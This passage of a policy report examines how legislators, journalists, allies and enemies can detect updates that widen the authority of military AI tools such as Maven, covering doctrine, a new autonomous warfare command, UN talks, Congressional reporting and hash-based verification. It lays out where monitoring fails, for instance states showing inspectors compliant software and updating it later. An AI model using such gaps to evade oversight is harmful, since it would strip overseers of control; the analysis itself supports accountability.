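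Meanwhile, the old version goes out of date. It lacks later security fixes, its authorisation to run on the network may lapse, and it may not recognise the enemy's latest decoys. The supplier may retire it, or the government may exclude the supplier. If the models that replaced Claude proved worse at some of Maven's tasks, the Pentagon could not simply switch Claude back on while its supplier remains excluded.

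The programme could set a 90-day deadline for deciding whether to accept the change or go back. Until then, it could keep the old version running on live reports, with its output hidden from officers. This would show whether the old version still works well enough to be worth returning to.

If it doesn't, the programme can keep the new model and reduce what it controls. It could limit the number of proposals to what officers have time to check, withdraw a permission, or require a second review for the kinds of cases where officers missed seeded errors. Any of these would slow the work, and staff would have to handle more cases by hand and would make some mistakes themselves.

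## What people outside the programme can see, and how early

A programme can check its own logs to find out how its officers use a new model, but legislators, journalists, allies and enemies usually can't see those logs. They have to infer what the software decides from what they observe or are told, and most of the signs they watch stay the same when the software changes.

### Signs that an update leaves unchanged

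| Sign | What outsiders can learn from it | What an update that widens authority does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and other imagery | The number, type and location of aircraft, launchers and data centres | Nothing |
| Hardware purchases | Whether a drone has the chip and camera that autonomy needs | Nothing, if the hardware is already fitted |
| Doctrine | What the armed forces permit and expect | Nothing, unless somebody also rewrites the rules |
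| Budgets | How much money goes to a type of system | Usually nothing, because existing software funds can pay for the update |
| New commands | Who will be in charge | Nothing |
| Exercises | How a system behaves in front of observers | It may change what they see |

Outsiders can see some changes at military exercises that they would otherwise miss. If one operator ran four drones last year and runs 40 this year, an observer can count them. But the hosts choose what to show, and a tool such as Maven gives an observer little to watch, because the officers sit at the same screens and press the same buttons after an update as before.

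Even a very large budget can reveal little about how much authority AI has. The Pentagon's 2027 request included $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). That figure shows that the department wants a great many drones, but not whether their pilots will choose each target, since unlocking an autonomous mode already in the code might cost almost nothing.

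### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command shows how visible an organisational change can be. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 in a speech to hundreds of troops. The command, led by a four-star officer, is to supply drones and other autonomous systems to all the services. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, the US military has 11 combatant commands, and the last new one was Space Command in 2019.

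A new command also needs other people's cooperation, which creates more public evidence. The Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the president would have to notify Congress within 60 days of establishing the command, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The start-up money is meant to come from a budget bill, but *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the bill's passage was in doubt. Vincent (2026) obtained a leaked memo two days after officials issued it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reported that the officials planned to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command operating by 1 October 2027.

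Outsiders therefore had about a year's notice. They learned about numbers, money and organisation. The mission stated in the leaked memo is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which could describe drones that decide a great deal or very little.

The National Law Review reports that a Senate proposal for a similar command would give that command operational test authority. If the proposal became law, an organisation set up to speed the adoption of autonomous systems could also help decide whether new versions had been tested well enough. Outsiders would then know whom to ask about an update, but they still wouldn't know when one had happened.

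### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Doctrine bears more directly on who decides, but outsiders may not see it. The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026. The public first heard of it on 25 June, when Bloomberg described a copy it had reviewed (NDTV carried the story). The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon doesn't release it.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions. It then describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, and says the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. On the ten-level scale of automation, that is a move from level 5, where the computer acts only after approval, to level 6 or higher. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible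 for following the law of war. It says clear ethical guidelines are needed but doesn't supply them.

The latest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018, and the Pentagon had already revised it once since then, in September 2024, before this revision. Anyone relying on the public edition would have missed both changes. Earlier editions have sometimes become public through Freedom of Information requests, so the newer ones may eventually too.

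Even a reader with the full text of the doctrine couldn't tell what any fielded system does. The new chapter describes a possible future way of working, which a unit may take years to adopt or may already have software capable of supporting. The doctrine is evidence only that a change in formal authority is under discussion.

### Why software autonomy is hard to verify

Arms-control researchers have worked on a harder version of this problem, in which one state has to check whether another is cheating. Traditional agreements often limit objects that inspectors can count, such as missiles and launchers. But the same drone may need a pilot to steer it to the target or may find the target alone, depending on its software.

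In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that a state could show inspectors compliant software and update it after they left. They considered ways to address this, including intrusive inspections and limits on a system's physical characteristics, its observable behaviour or the computing hardware behind it.

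*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) proposes checking afterwards how the software was used, since outsiders can't read it in advance. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann wrote the paper for a group of academics who want to restrict such weapons. A state would record each attack, including what the operator saw and did. It would keep the record secret but deposit a *hash* of it with an international body. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. If an attack later seemed suspicious, the state could produce the record, and inspectors could check that it matched the deposited hash.

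Random checks would make this stronger. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 attacks in a year, and no operator approved the target in 50 of them. Inspectors who open 60 records at random have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If there were only five such attacks, the chance would be about 27%, so random checks are better at detecting a widespread practice than a rare one.

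However, a matching hash proves only that nobody altered the record after depositing it. A state could deposit a false record or leave out an attack. The method also works poorly for one-way attack drones. If a drone loses its radio link, picks its own target and explodes, the explosion may destroy the only record of its last minute. Inspectors would most want evidence about these attacks.

For a decision-support tool, the most informative part of the record would be the time that each approval took.

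Inspectors could examine one version of the code, compute its hash and later confirm that a drone still runs that version. But every legitimate update would change the hash, and Ukrainian developers retrain their models on recent combat footage. Inspectors also couldn't learn how a large model behaves by reading its files, so they would have to run it on test cases. A state has good reason to refuse that, since anyone who can run its target-recognition model can look for decoys that fool it.

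Limits on hardware last longer. A drone without a suitable chip can't run the software, and a gun that fires only when a person closes a physical switch will still work that way after any software update. But the same chip may also provide navigation or stabilise the image, which few states would give up. The chips are also small and cheap enough to add later.

These methods would be easier to use within one country, because the inspectors could be cleared officials who aren't looking for ways to defeat the weapon. For example, the programme that runs the invented building tool could compute a separate hash each night for the model, the prompt, the permissions and the thresholds, and send all four to an inspector general. The inspector would see none of the contents but would know if the prompt changed on 14 May, and could ask for both versions. Correcting a spelling mistake would also change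 the hash, so the inspector couldn't tell from the hash alone whether a change mattered. If a supplier hosts the model, the supplier would have to compute the model's hash, and the inspector would have to trust it or have a way to check it.

### The UN talks of September and November 2026

International rules could give outsiders a reason to demand records like these. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and takes decisions by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, an expert group that met in Geneva in September 2026 adopted its final report, with a set of elements for a possible agreement.

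The elements lost several provisions on the last day. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report based on documents and three anonymous sources, the United States and Russia spent nearly 15 hours revising the text in a closed session. They removed requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack. Neither government responded to the Post. Human Rights Watch separately reported that the final text had dropped references to explainability and traceability.

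The loss of traceability matters most for detecting updates. Traceability means being able to work back from an outcome to the software, data and people that produced it, which requires version records. Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks, had already recorded complaints early in 2026 that a draft omitted previously agreed wording on traceability, predictability and reliability.

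The deleted rule on human review might have applied to targets proposed by tools such as Maven as well as to autonomous weapons. The rule alone would have done little to ensure careful review, since an officer could approve a list in a few seconds and claim to have reviewed it. The final text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for compliance with international law. According to Segye Ilbo, the Post also noted that some of the deleted provisions resemble ones in the 2023 US directive, so the US may have objected more to having international rules than to their content.

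*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that in November the convention's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, citing Reuters) says that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument.

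Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November result a significant achievement but acknowledged a "glass half full or half empty" scenario (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The result offers almost nothing to anyone hoping to inspect a foreign system's software. The mandate runs until 2028, and any agreement after that may be voluntary, may contain no inspections and may cover only autonomous weapons.

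### Traces that do exist

In the meantime, outsiders have to use evidence that armed forces, suppliers and wars produce for other reasons.

| Trace | Who can reach it | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement criteria | Anyone, if the buyer publishes them | How quickly the buyer wants new models and for which uses | Whether a particular system changed |
| Contract notices | Anyone, for many unclassified contracts | The supplier, the price and the broad purpose | Model versions, prompts and permissions |
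| Suppliers' release notes | Customers, and often the public | New versions and features | Settings in the military copy |
| Authorisation records | Officials, and auditors with access | Which software may run on which network | How much it decides |
| Reports to legislatures | Committees, and the public if they release them | Approvals, waivers and spending | Changes since the last report |
| Leaks | Reporters, then everyone | Almost anything | Whatever no insider thinks worth leaking |
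| Incidents | Investigators, then sometimes the public | What happened in one bad case | Changes that cause no accident |
| Conduct in combat | The enemy, and people nearby | Behaviour that differs from last month's | Whether software or a person caused it |

The public evidence is most informative about intentions. Hegseth's January memo made public the 30-day target for new models, which suggested that frequent swaps were likely. Contract wording such as "any lawful use" can show that formal authority has widened. An outsider could conclude from such documents that Maven's models would probably change during 2026, but could not tell on what day they changed or what the officers did differently.

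More specific records usually stay inside the programme. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the software instruction's record of AI models goes into an evidence package for assessing risk, but does not suggest that the public gets a copy. Authorisation records may also give less warning than they used to. The Pentagon wants to cut approval times for counter-drone systems from months to days or weeks, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A congressional aide who hears that an approval is pending would then have much less time to ask about it.

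Much of what the public knows about Claude's role in Maven came from leaks, but leaks tend to follow quarrels and large events. Many people had reasons to talk about a supplier that the government had blacklisted. If an administrator lowers a confidence threshold, perhaps three people know, and they may not think it newsworthy.

An enemy may notice a change before the attacker's legislature does. If jammers stop eight of every ten drones one week and only two the next, the defenders can collect wrecks and check whether the chips and cameras have changed. If they haven't, software is the most likely explanation. The defenders still wouldn't know whether the drones now choose targets or only keep following targets that pilots picked. Maven leaves no wrecks to examine, and the other side sees only strikes, which look the same whether an officer studied the target for four hours or for 14 seconds.

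### What Congress gets to see

Members of Congress can demand information that journalists can't, but the regular reports they receive are mainly about weapons. A law passed for the 2025 budget year requires the Pentagon to report annually, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapon systems it has approved and deployed. The Pentagon must also tell the defence committees about changes to Directive 3000.09 and about waivers of senior review. These requirements don't cover a model swap in a decision-support tool.

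Auditors can fill part of the gap. In the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. But a one-time survey doesn't cover later updates. The Pentagon also has few specialists of its own. Its Responsible AI Division was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

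The defence bill for the 2027 budget year could add to this. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules for autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, give operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of "target selection data and logic". The draft would also write the senior-review process into law, create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

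The record-keeping rule would help most with updates. If the records covered the model version and the evidence it used, an investigator could compare target selection before and after a swap. How much the rule helped outsiders would depend on whether Congress or its auditors could read the records. The draft also relies on the operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

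The House version of the FY 2027 defence policy bill would set up a programme to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme would catch malfunctions, but probably not a tool that takes over more decisions while working normally. The bill would also create a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, so it could increase both model swaps and the reporting of failures.

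None of this was law by early December. The House passed its bill on 22 July, but a week earlier the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, partly because Democrats objected to the military action against Iran. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a vote on a package that might include a compromise defence bill. He said negotiators were still working and the text might come out that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). It was unclear whether the autonomous-weapons provisions had survived. Democrats, who have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, take control of both chambers in January and could revive the provisions if the bill fails.

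### How much warning each sign gives

| Change | When it takes effect | When outsiders learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Warfare Command | 1 October 2027, if the plan holds | 30 September 2026, about a year before |
| Revised targeting doctrine | April 2026 | 25 June 2026, 8 to 12 weeks after |
| Claude's replacement in Maven | "Months" before September 2026, by Michael's account | The order in February, the completed move in September |
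| A newly released model | Within 30 days of release, if the Pentagon meets its target | No fixed date |
| A changed setting | Minutes after someone edits it | Possibly never |

Outsiders get early warning of changes that need other people's consent. A new military command, for example, needs a commander, a budget and a place in the hierarchy, each of which takes months to arrange. Editing a threshold may need only a password, so outsiders may get no warning of it.

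An annual report is a poor way to follow changes in the second group. If a change is equally likely on any day of the year, the next report is six months away on average, plus the time officials need to write and clear the text. The leading model on the capabilities index published by the research organisation Epoch AI has changed about every seven weeks, so a system that always used the leader would change models about seven times between annual reports.

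Fielded systems almost certainly change models less often than that. The lead on the index passes between companies, some of which may lack approval for classified networks or, like Anthropic, may be excluded from them. Delivery can be slow, as it was for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, and a programme can skip a version because its users are content with the old one. The Pentagon's 30-day target limits the wait for a new model, not the interval between swaps, so it doesn't show how often models change. Seven a year is therefore an illustrative upper figure for model swaps, but a programme could edit prompts, permissions and thresholds every day.

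Shorter reporting intervals would help, but a monthly report on each of 300 AI projects would give the committees 3,600 reports a year. Their staff would be as overloaded as the officers in the example with 1,000 reports. Tying these notices to a measure of use, like the suggested trigger for a fresh review, would be more practical.

### The objection that integration is visible

The best argument against the idea that these changes are invisible is that an update can widen a system's authority only over things the system is already connected to. If Maven has no link to a missile battery, no model, however capable, can use Maven to fire the missiles. Building such links often takes contracts, engineers, tests and money, and these leave traces. An outsider could therefore keep a list of what each system is connected to and treat it as a limit on what any update could do.

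Outsiders can track changes to weapons fairly well. For example, analysts learned from Auterion's announcement about its flight computers roughly how many Ukrainian drones could receive an upgrade. Reporters found that Maven's interface recommends weapons and munitions for targets, which suggests where its authority could grow next. The planned command for autonomous systems may make more integration visible, because a single office will have to explain its purchases to Congress.

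But a system may currently do far less than its limit allows. The invented building tool had the same connections before and after its update, yet the share of cases it settled rose from 8% to 80%. A list of those connections would have been accurate on both days, and outsiders could have learned from it that such a rise was possible, but not that it had happened.

Software connections are also much harder to see than cables. An administrator can connect two programs that already run in the same data centre by granting a permission. The January memo requires documented interfaces, which are meant to make such connections easy. The Senate's defence bill would go further and set up a department-wide "ecosystem" for AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. If most systems end up reachable from a common platform,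 a list of connections will include nearly everything and will no longer help outsiders tell a tool that drafts requests from one that sends them.
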